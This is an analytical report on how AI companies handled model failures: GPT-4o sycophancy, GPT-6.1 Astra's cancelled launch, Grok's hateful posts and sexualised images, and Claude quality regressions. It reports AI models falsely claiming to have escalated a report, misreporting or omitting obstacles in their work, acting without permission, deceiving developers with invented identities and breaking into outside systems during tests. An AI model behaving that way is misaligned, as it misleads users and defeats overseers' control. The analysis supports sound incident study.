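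The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers were concerned about changes in tone and style, and a few reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

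The A/B test deserved less weight than it received. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a sycophantic model was likely to do well. The training had also used people's ratings as a reward, so the test partly repeated the mistake it was meant to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten is harmfully sycophantic, and that users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the sound ones. A good A/B result then raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to about 11%, which is almost no information about this fault.

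If expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 11% to about 27%. A vague feeling from a few people can be better evidence than a favourable statistic from many if the fault affects only the feeling.

OpenAI's verdict on itself partly reflects hindsight. At 27%, most updates that made testers uneasy would still be fine, and cancelling them all would waste a lot of good work. But OpenAI could have held the update briefly and tested the testers' specific concern, for example by giving both versions the same messages from users who were plainly mistaken or distressed. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and, for some releases, an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who want to give direct feedback.

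### How good was the known-good version?

OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced than the update, which does not mean it was free of sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April release. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, so the old version had never passed a test for it. People trusted it mainly because it had been in use without a comparable outcry.

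The case of Allan Brooks shows some of what could still go wrong. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed, with Brooks's permission, more than a million words of his conversations with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. It persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the National Security Agency and other government bodies. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

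Brooks's experience dates from May 2025, after OpenAI had removed the April update, so the update probably didn't cause it. He was probably using the restored GPT-4o, since that was ChatGPT's default model. The dates alone can't confirm this, because subscribers could choose other models and OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o again during the month.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It falsely assured him that it had done so and that a human would review the case as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged a conversation. Adler also mentions a distressed user who died that April after coming to believe that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. ChatGPT's false claims about its own abilities were a separate problem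 from its excessive praise, and OpenAI did not intend the rollback to fix them.

One extreme case can't show how often the restored version harmed people, and Adler's analysis does not compare that version with the April update, which may well have been much worse. If it was, OpenAI was right to revert even if the restored version also reinforced delusions. Brooks's experience is better evidence that a company shouldn't consider an incident over once the rollback is complete. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so OpenAI could have used them to look for the remaining faults.

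OpenAI's later work also implies that much remained to repair. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October, about five months after the rollback, that improved how ChatGPT responded to people in distress. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. It also introduced tests for emotional reliance. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model by then (removing GPT-4o in August itself caused distress), so these percentages don't measure the version restored in April. But the five-month gap suggests that a proper repair can take much longer than a rollback.

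### People the rollback did not reach

Restoring the old weights could not help anyone who had already sent an angry message or abandoned a treatment because ChatGPT had encouraged it. Conversations with the withdrawn version also remained, and users who reopened one could read the same encouragement again.

OpenAI's two posts described planned improvements to training, testing, personalisation and future announcements, but neither proposed contacting the people who had received the faulty answers. A message to everyone who had used the update would have reached many people with nothing to worry about and might have frightened some of them. But OpenAI could have placed a notice on conversations from those days, saying that the model had been too ready to agree and that users should reconsider any important advice. This might have reached people who liked their answers and had no reason to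 suspect them.

Even when a user reports harm, the report may not reach anyone who can act on it. Brooks told OpenAI's support team that the experience had a "severe psychological impact" on him, and he offered full transcripts. By Adler's account, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it kept. Brooks objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic message about the mistakes chatbots make. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, but got no sign that anyone able to act had seen them.

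Adler accepts that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that many support workers have no training for users in crisis. But when an operator sends standard replies to such reports, the user gets no help and engineers don't learn that the restored version is harming people too. In April 2025, public complaints about flattery had helped OpenAI notice its mistake within days. Brooks complained privately about something much more serious, and the company had no working way to get his complaint to the people who could revert or repair a model.

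### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopping before release

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, and said it would act on imprecise measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. Nearly seventeen months later it cancelled a major release over two behaviour problems.

By then OpenAI was testing for many more of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 3 September 2026, has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and handling simulated conversations about mental health. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and could block even internal use of a model.

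The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled the launch after The Wall Street Journal revealed the decision on 28 September. The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and to do harder tasks with less human help. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal's report that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

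Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up on tasks too easily. She described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it becomes difficult. That may partly explain the fault, since a model that learns to overcome obstacles could treat a missing permission as another one. OpenAI could cancel the launch without knowing whether this was the cause, just as it had reverted GPT-4o without an explanation.

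Cancelling was an easier decision in most other respects. No customer had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, so there was no public harm to stop and no live traffic to switch back. Engineers still had the model and the tests that had exposed its faults, so they lost no evidence, and they could spend weeks on the diagnosis without exposing anyone to those faults. In the cost rule, the chance of preventing the release's harm is close to 1, the switching time is zero, and the fixed cost of switching mostly disappears. The company mainly has to judge whether the extra harm from releasing would outweigh the benefits that cancelling delays.

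Waiting still had drawbacks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that OpenAI lost a new model just before its developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to its competitor Anthropic. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects to a private company making it alone, since the company and its rivals all have strong financial reasons to release. OpenAI said it would still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety failings.

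Cancelling a launch also leaves the faults of earlier models unfixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production. The UK's AI Security Institute published a less favourable result on the day the cancellation became public. According to Jackson, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

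The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour outside one is uncertain. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the results concerning, partly because the model attacked targets that it had described as real. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on one test therefore did not prove that it stayed within its limits generally. Users kept that version when OpenAI cancelled its successor.

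Keeping a model from the public also doesn't prevent every kind of exposure. Stanciuc describes incidents earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's test models reached systems outside the company. One agent gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, and others broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. An operator that blocks a release but keeps running the model internally still has to contain it.

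The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise of May 2025, but the promise may not be the reason for it. OpenAI was also under pressure from the 2026 incidents and had already suspended the training that let its most capable models use tools. The cancellation also tested only the easier half of the promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed explicit tests. The April 2025 model was a harder case because it did well on the tests but left a few experts uneasy. OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that it would block a launch on unease alone.

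OpenAI's standard for release also allows some regression. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 despite a known fault, which it disclosed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though it was presumably milder.

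## Grok in July 2025 and January 2026: switching off compared with narrowing a feature

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it still had a version it trusted. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had no obvious version to return to when its chatbot, Grok, began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X, so it switched off Grok's replies. In January 2026, when people were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images, xAI kept the image-editing feature running and narrowed it in steps.

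### July 2025: a shutdown after 16 hours

X users can tag "@grok" in a post, and Grok replies publicly. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It also posted instructions for harming the political commentator Will Stancil, as The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports.

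The Dutch web page *groks instructies* preserves the explanation that xAI published late on 11 July. xAI blamed a change to the code that prepares the language model's input. The change added eleven old instructions to that input. xAI said that the model's weights were not at fault and that its other Grok services kept working normally.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI publishes a new line in Grok's system prompt about "politically incorrect" claims |
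| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | The code change goes live |
| 8 July, morning | xAI staff notice bad replies and start investigating |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches @grok off on X |
| 8 July, night | xAI removes the line it had added on 6 July |
| 11 July, late at night | xAI publishes its explanation |

The faulty instructions were active for 16 hours. For at least the last three, xAI knew something was wrong and was looking for the cause while Grok kept posting. xAI acted because of "increased abusive usage", not because it had found the cause. Switching Grok off required no diagnosis, so the company could have done it that morning. But a few vile replies at 9 a.m. may have looked like the result of ordinary trolling, since people often try to provoke Grok into saying something outrageous.

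A rollback would have been harder to choose than a shutdown, which stops the posts whichever change is to blame. Besides the changes of 6 and 7 July, xAI had released a software update on 4 July, and Information Age dates the first antisemitic posts to the period after that update. An engineer looking for a known-good version on the afternoon of 8 July would have had to consider three recent changes. Reverting only the published prompt would have left the eleven old instructions in place.

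Switching off Grok's written replies on X also took little away from users. For a time Grok could still make images there, and anyone who wanted a written answer could open the separate Grok app. In the cost rule, the chance of stopping the harm was close to 1, the switching time was close to zero and the lost value was small. Grok was writing replies on X again by the time Engadget covered the explanation.

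The shutdown did nothing about posts that people had already seen. That evening xAI said it was working to remove them, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports, but by then they had spread widely. They also affected the newer Grok 4, which searched the web when people asked about its identity, at a time when the web was full of jokes about MechaHitler. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI releases, describes a prompt change a week later that addressed this "Hitler surname problem" by telling Grok 4 not to trust what others wrote about it.

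### Finding the bad lines by ablation

With Grok's replies switched off, xAI could look for the cause without exposing anyone to more of them. Engineers still had the unchanged model, the eleven added lines and the public threads in which Grok had misbehaved, so they could feed those threads to a private copy and see what it wrote. xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments", but doesn't say when or on what copy. Some may have taken place before the shutdown, since the investigation began that morning.

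The simplest ablation removes one line at a time, which takes eleven tests. Each test needs many replays, because a model can answer the same post differently each time. This method can miss a line if another line has the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy gives 30 hateful replies in 100 with all eleven lines in place. Removing only the instruction to reflect the tone of a post leaves 28, and removing only the instruction to reply like a human leaves 27, so both lines look almost harmless. But removing both leaves only 6, because either line alone leads Grok to imitate the people around it.

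To catch this, engineers can also remove each of the 55 possible pairs of lines, or start from a clean prompt and add one line at a time. Testing every combination would take 2,048 tests, which is feasible on a private copy. In public, even the eleven simple tests would have produced about 300 hateful posts at the rates in this example.

xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to go along with hateful posts earlier in the thread. It deleted the eleven lines and replayed the threads that had caused trouble to check that the problem was gone.

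That is a sensible procedure, but xAI published no rates, so outsiders can't judge how strong the result was. The explanation also omits the line of 6 July, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The Wall Street Journal found in xAI's public logs that this line was removed on the night of the shutdown. The timing somewhat favours xAI's account, since the line had been in place for a day or more before the worst posts. But the line may have made the others more dangerous, and xAI removed them all. Engadget also notes that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without prompting, which is hard to explain if it was only echoing users.

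### Whether the May fix reached the weakness

The July 2025 incident was the third time that year that xAI had traced embarrassing behavior by Grok to its instructions. In February, Grok briefly censored certain sources, and Nolan (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt both times.

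After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Whoever made the May change had got around the existing review process.

The first two measures are aimed at someone who edits the prompt without permission, which nobody had to do to cause the July incident. Old code added the instructions after the point at which a reviewer would have read the prompt, and they presumably did not appear in the published version either. The line of 6 July was published, but that didn't prevent the incident. The monitoring team should have been more useful. If it was already working by July, it either missed the posts overnight or could not switch Grok off.

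In both May and July, xAI did not reliably check the complete text that Grok received in production. A program could compare that text with an approved copy and hold back replies whenever the two differ, which would catch both unauthorised edits and coding mistakes. In July xAI said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks, which sound closer to what was needed.

### January 2026: narrowing in steps

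The next failure came from a feature doing what users asked, so better checks on Grok's instructions would not have prevented it. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a button that let people edit any image on the network with Grok. Use surged two days later, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

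PPC Land (2026), in an account of a later Dutch judgment, gives most of the following dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | xAI adds filters against requests for sexualised content involving minors |
| 8 January (9 January in Europe) | X limits image-making through the @grok account to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
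| 14 January | X announces a block on edits that show real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers too |
| 20 January | xAI says it has tightened the limits on nudity and on editing again |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court bans Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands |

Sixteen days after the launch, xAI first blocked all users from using Grok to undress adults in images. In July 2025, it had switched off Grok's replies after 16 hours.

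People could get around each restriction on Grok's image tools. Belanger (2026) reported in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* that people could still edit images without paying after X restricted the @grok account. The separate app also remained free, Arab News reported in *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026). The block of 14 January applied to paying users, but TechSpot (2026) noted reports that it was easy to bypass. Two days later, The Guardian used Grok to make short videos of real women being stripped to bikinis and posted them on X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the @grok account now ignored most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website continued to make sexual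 content in private.

### How many images Grok made

Conger and her colleagues at The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

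The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 of children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, this gives about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The total is higher than the newspaper's partly because it includes men and children. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 examples. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

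Musk sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study, so it isn't a neutral party, but other counts support its count. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. About 81% of those people appeared to be women. That comes to about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's 41%. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from the @grok account over 24 hours. The newspaper's estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour.

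None of these methods established whether the person in a picture was real or had consented. The Center counted even images of people in swimwear, so the totals include some that harmed nobody. If a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

### xAI's reasons for keeping the feature

xAI set out its position most fully when it had to defend itself in Amsterdam. It argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, as Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. It also said its safeguards were working, and counted the limit to paying subscribers among them.

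X did not explain at the time why payment would help. TechSpot presumed that subscribers would behave because X held their names and card details. This reasoning has some merit, since people the police can trace have more to lose, and Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly after the change. But people who didn't want to give their details could use the free app, and identifying a subscriber helps only after the image exists. Lawmakers and victims called the measure "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

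On 6 March 2026 the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted such images of real people. Three days later Offlimits, the Dutch nonprofit that brought the case, tested the safeguards and was able to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, without Grok checking for consent. Offlimits said that both free and paid accounts could still produce illegal images.

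xAI was right that no filter stops all abuse, but that is a poor argument for narrowing the feature. xAI could have switched off the editing of photographs and kept the rest of Grok, just as it had switched off written replies on X in July and kept everything else. If a company can't make a filter reliable, and each failure may do permanent harm, it has more reason to withdraw the feature.

### When a partial restriction is enough

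Narrowing a feature is sometimes the better choice, and the cost rule can be adapted to show when. Let *h* be the excess harm per hour from the unrestricted feature and *c* the value users would lose per hour if the operator switched it off. Suppose the limits stop a share *a* of the harm and remove a share *d* of the value. Narrowing is better than switching off only if the remaining value exceeds the remaining harm:

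(1 − d)·c > (1 − a)·h

If the limits stop 90% of a feature's harm and remove 20% of its value to users, narrowing the feature is better than switching it off as long as the original harm was less than eight times the original value. Many faults meet that test, and an image tool that sometimes draws hands badly or refuses harmless requests would meet it easily.

The benefit of Grok's image editing almost certainly did not justify leaving it on with limits. Limits that stopped 90% of the sexualised images of women would have left about 830 an hour, or 20,000 a day. At the Center's estimated rate, about 210 sexualised images of children would also have remained each day. The benefit was the convenience of an editing button that nobody on X had used before 29 December.

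Some people would surely have gone to another "nudifying" tool, but a substantial part of this harm was probably still excess harm. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok passed those figures within days, and it posted its images on the network where many of the victims had their own accounts.

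The comparison also depends on what people can undo. An operator can restore a disabled feature in minutes, because the weights and code are still there, but it cannot recall an image that has circulated. X can delete a post, but not the copies on other people's phones and on other sites. On 5 January a woman told Grok to delete a sexualised picture of her immediately. Even if it had, she could not have known who, if anyone, had saved it. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee. Abusers had made illegal images of one of them from school yearbook and homecoming photographs and spread them online.

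The harm from the July 2025 posts could not be fully undone either. Copies survived, and instructions for attacking a named man could have led to violence. But other people could see that an antisemitic rant came from a malfunctioning chatbot and say so, whereas explaining that a realistic sexual image of a particular person is fake does not restore her privacy.

This is why option value favours switching off first. If xAI had disabled photo editing in the first days of January, it could have tested its filters on a private copy and restored the feature once they worked. Users would have gone without photo editing for a few weeks. Instead, xAI narrowed the feature while it was still public, and so used real people's photographs to find out where its filters failed.

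### Whether January was a diagnosis problem

In July xAI didn't know why Grok was posting hateful content, but in January the basic cause was clear. Users asked for sexualised images, and Grok had too few safeguards to refuse them. AI Forensics published that conclusion on 5 January, three days before the paywall.

The safeguards appear to have been missing partly by choice. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that xAI's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. X had published three annual reports on its service's risks without assessing Grok in any of them. In a lawsuit, the state of Virginia alleges that Grok's published prompt told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such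 as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The company disputes this account and blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool.

The argument for leaving a system running while engineers find the cause hardly applied in January, because nearly all of T in the cost rule was repair time, and the repair is still incomplete. xAI could not list in advance every wording that would get past its filters, and users openly shared new ones. This made it uncertain whether the mitigation would work, which is a good reason to test it before anyone can use the feature.

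Testing faced a legal obstacle. The companies admitted in Amsterdam that they had not tried prompts that mentioned a child's age, because doing so would be illegal. The court thought this was hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not produce such images. A partial solution would be to send test requests to the input filter alone, with the image generator disconnected so that no image is produced, and see which requests the filter lets through. This wouldn't show what the generator would do with a request that looks innocent, so some risk would remain however carefully xAI tested.

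The incentives also differed. Hardly any customer wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler, and the posts embarrassed xAI under its own name. The image feature, however, was popular. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, reported the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Most of the people harmed by the feature were not using it. A company that weighs only its users' enjoyment against its own losses will therefore undercount the harm, even if it reasons carefully.

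### What regulators and courts have done since

Governments faced a choice similar to the operator's, since they could block Grok at once or investigate first. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. Britain and the European Union investigated, and neither had reached a decision by early December 2026.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that the regulator has narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. Ofcom has not issued even provisional findings on the images that started the case. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) suggested a new power to require a service to take interim action in urgent cases. Vergnolle reports that the European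 Commission's investigation was also still open on 3 December, in the week that a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

The Amsterdam court ruled faster, 35 days after the case was filed, because Offlimits asked for a preliminary order. The court did not finally settle whether the companies were liable. It found that they must prevent unlawful images even though users write the prompts, and that they had not shown that their safeguards worked (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make such images. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it breaks the order, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph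 lives.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The article adds that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that xAI was itself being sued by plaintiffs who held it responsible for such images. In November, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that some of the people suing xAI allege that Grok made naked images from photographs taken of them as children.

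Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia argued that the paywall had not stopped people from making the images but "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

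Part of Virginia's case is its claim that X misled people in January 2026 when it announced limits on undressing real people, because the app and the website still allowed it. When xAI switched off Grok's replies in July 2025, anyone on X could see that they had stopped. When a company keeps a feature running with filters, the public has to trust that the filters work, and the company may have to prove in court that they do.

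## Claude's quality failures in 2025 and 2026: no single change to revert

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, began complaining that its answers had become worse. Each time, Anthropic took weeks to work out why. The degraded answers often contained faulty computer code but were not dangerous. An operator needs to know which change to revert, but Anthropic had several faults at once, each affecting different users, so reverting any one change would have left the other faults in place.

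### Three faults in August and September 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the trouble in 2025 came entirely from the serving code.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error begins to affect 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 |
| 25 August | A faulty setting begins to corrupt output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing words exposes a compiler fault |
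| 28 August | Anthropic rolls back the faulty setting on Opus 4.1 |
| 29 August | A load-balancing change makes the routing error much worse |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back the faulty setting on Sonnet 4 |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverts the new word-choosing code on Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic reverts that code on Opus 3 |

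The routing error sent some ordinary, short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and those requests got worse answers. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-ups usually went there too.

Stickiness helps explain why users disagreed so sharply about whether anything was wrong. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong kind of server and get bad answers. If those messages are spread at random, about 330 people get at least one bad answer. If each person stays on one server throughout, eight people get only bad answers and the other 992 notice nothing. The real pattern was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong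 kind of server, and some of them were affected much more than others.

The faulty setting affected servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A change meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone writing in English could get a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer, and a programmer could get code with an obvious syntax error.

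Anthropic reverted this change one model at a time. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which the company said it had rolled back an update for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours and had then discovered the same problem in Opus 4. The notice doesn't name the faulty setting, but its dates and models match this change. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output for about five more days. Once engineers knew the update had damaged one model, they had good reason to revert it on every model that had received it. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) shows that Anthropic marked this incident as resolved early on 30 August, the day before the routing error peaked.

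The compiler fault had a longer history. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, discarding the least likely ones and picking at random from the rest. The model is too large for one chip, so many chips have to work out together which tokens are most likely. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later found that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

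They had found a real cause, but there was another. To save time, the chips used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens, and a fault in the compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this fault by accident. When Anthropic later went back to the old code, which was known-good only in the sense that it had worked, it restored both faults along with the workaround that hid them.

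### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic tested its updates on benchmarks and released them to small groups first, but neither step caught the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so one bad token in a long task may not change the final score. A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on an average score. For example, if Sonnet 4 normally answered 80% of a test's questions correctly but only 60% on the wrong servers, sending 0.8% of requests to those servers would lower the overall score by 0.16 of a percentage point. Engineers would need about half a million questions per version before that drop equalled twice the sampling error. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the score would fall by 3.2 points and engineers would need about 1,300 questions per version. If they tested the wrong servers separately, they would need about 40 questions per version.

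Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they often kept engineers from examining the bad answers they were trying to reproduce.

The reports that did reach them were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. The reports were also easy to doubt. Willison remarks that people who complain about a model getting worse often turn out to be mistaken.

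Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because it regarded such changes as routine. Reverting the change would presumably have brought the share of misrouted requests back down to about 0.8%, even if nobody knew that a routing error existed. This was probably the best rollback available that week, and choosing it would have required little more than a timestamped list of recent changes.

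### Reverting Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault

Anthropic first saw the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and reverted the new code there. It did the same for Opus 3 after users described similar problems. Engineers investigated Sonnet 4 at length and never reproduced the fault, but they reverted the code there too "out of an abundance of caution".

The engineers' failure to reproduce the fault was weak evidence that Sonnet 4 didn't have it. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Suppose the engineers initially put the chance that Sonnet 4 had the fault at 50%, and their search would miss a real fault 70% of the time. If the search found nothing, the probability would still be 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%.

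Users also lost almost nothing from going back. Engineers had found that the exact method of finding the most likely tokens was no longer much slower than the shortcut, so they could use it everywhere with a minor loss of efficiency. When the older version is nearly as good as the newer one, a rollback is justified even if it has only a modest chance of removing some harm.

The drawback is that outsiders may never learn whether Sonnet 4 had the fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the running notice on its status page, listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models on 9 September. In its postmortem eight days later, the company said only that the fault could have affected some Sonnet 4 requests. This hardly matters to users, but engineers who want to know how widely the fault spread have permanently lost a small piece of evidence.

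### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second episode involved Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company could immediately confirm that its serving code was sound. The continuous testing it had promised after the first episode may have helped. Finding the causes took much longer.

| Change | Began | Ended | Duration |
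|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April for some customers, 22 April for others | 34 to 49 days |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how long Claude thinks before it answers. More thinking generally produces better answers, but some people using Opus 4.6 at high effort waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, and the release notes copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* describe medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

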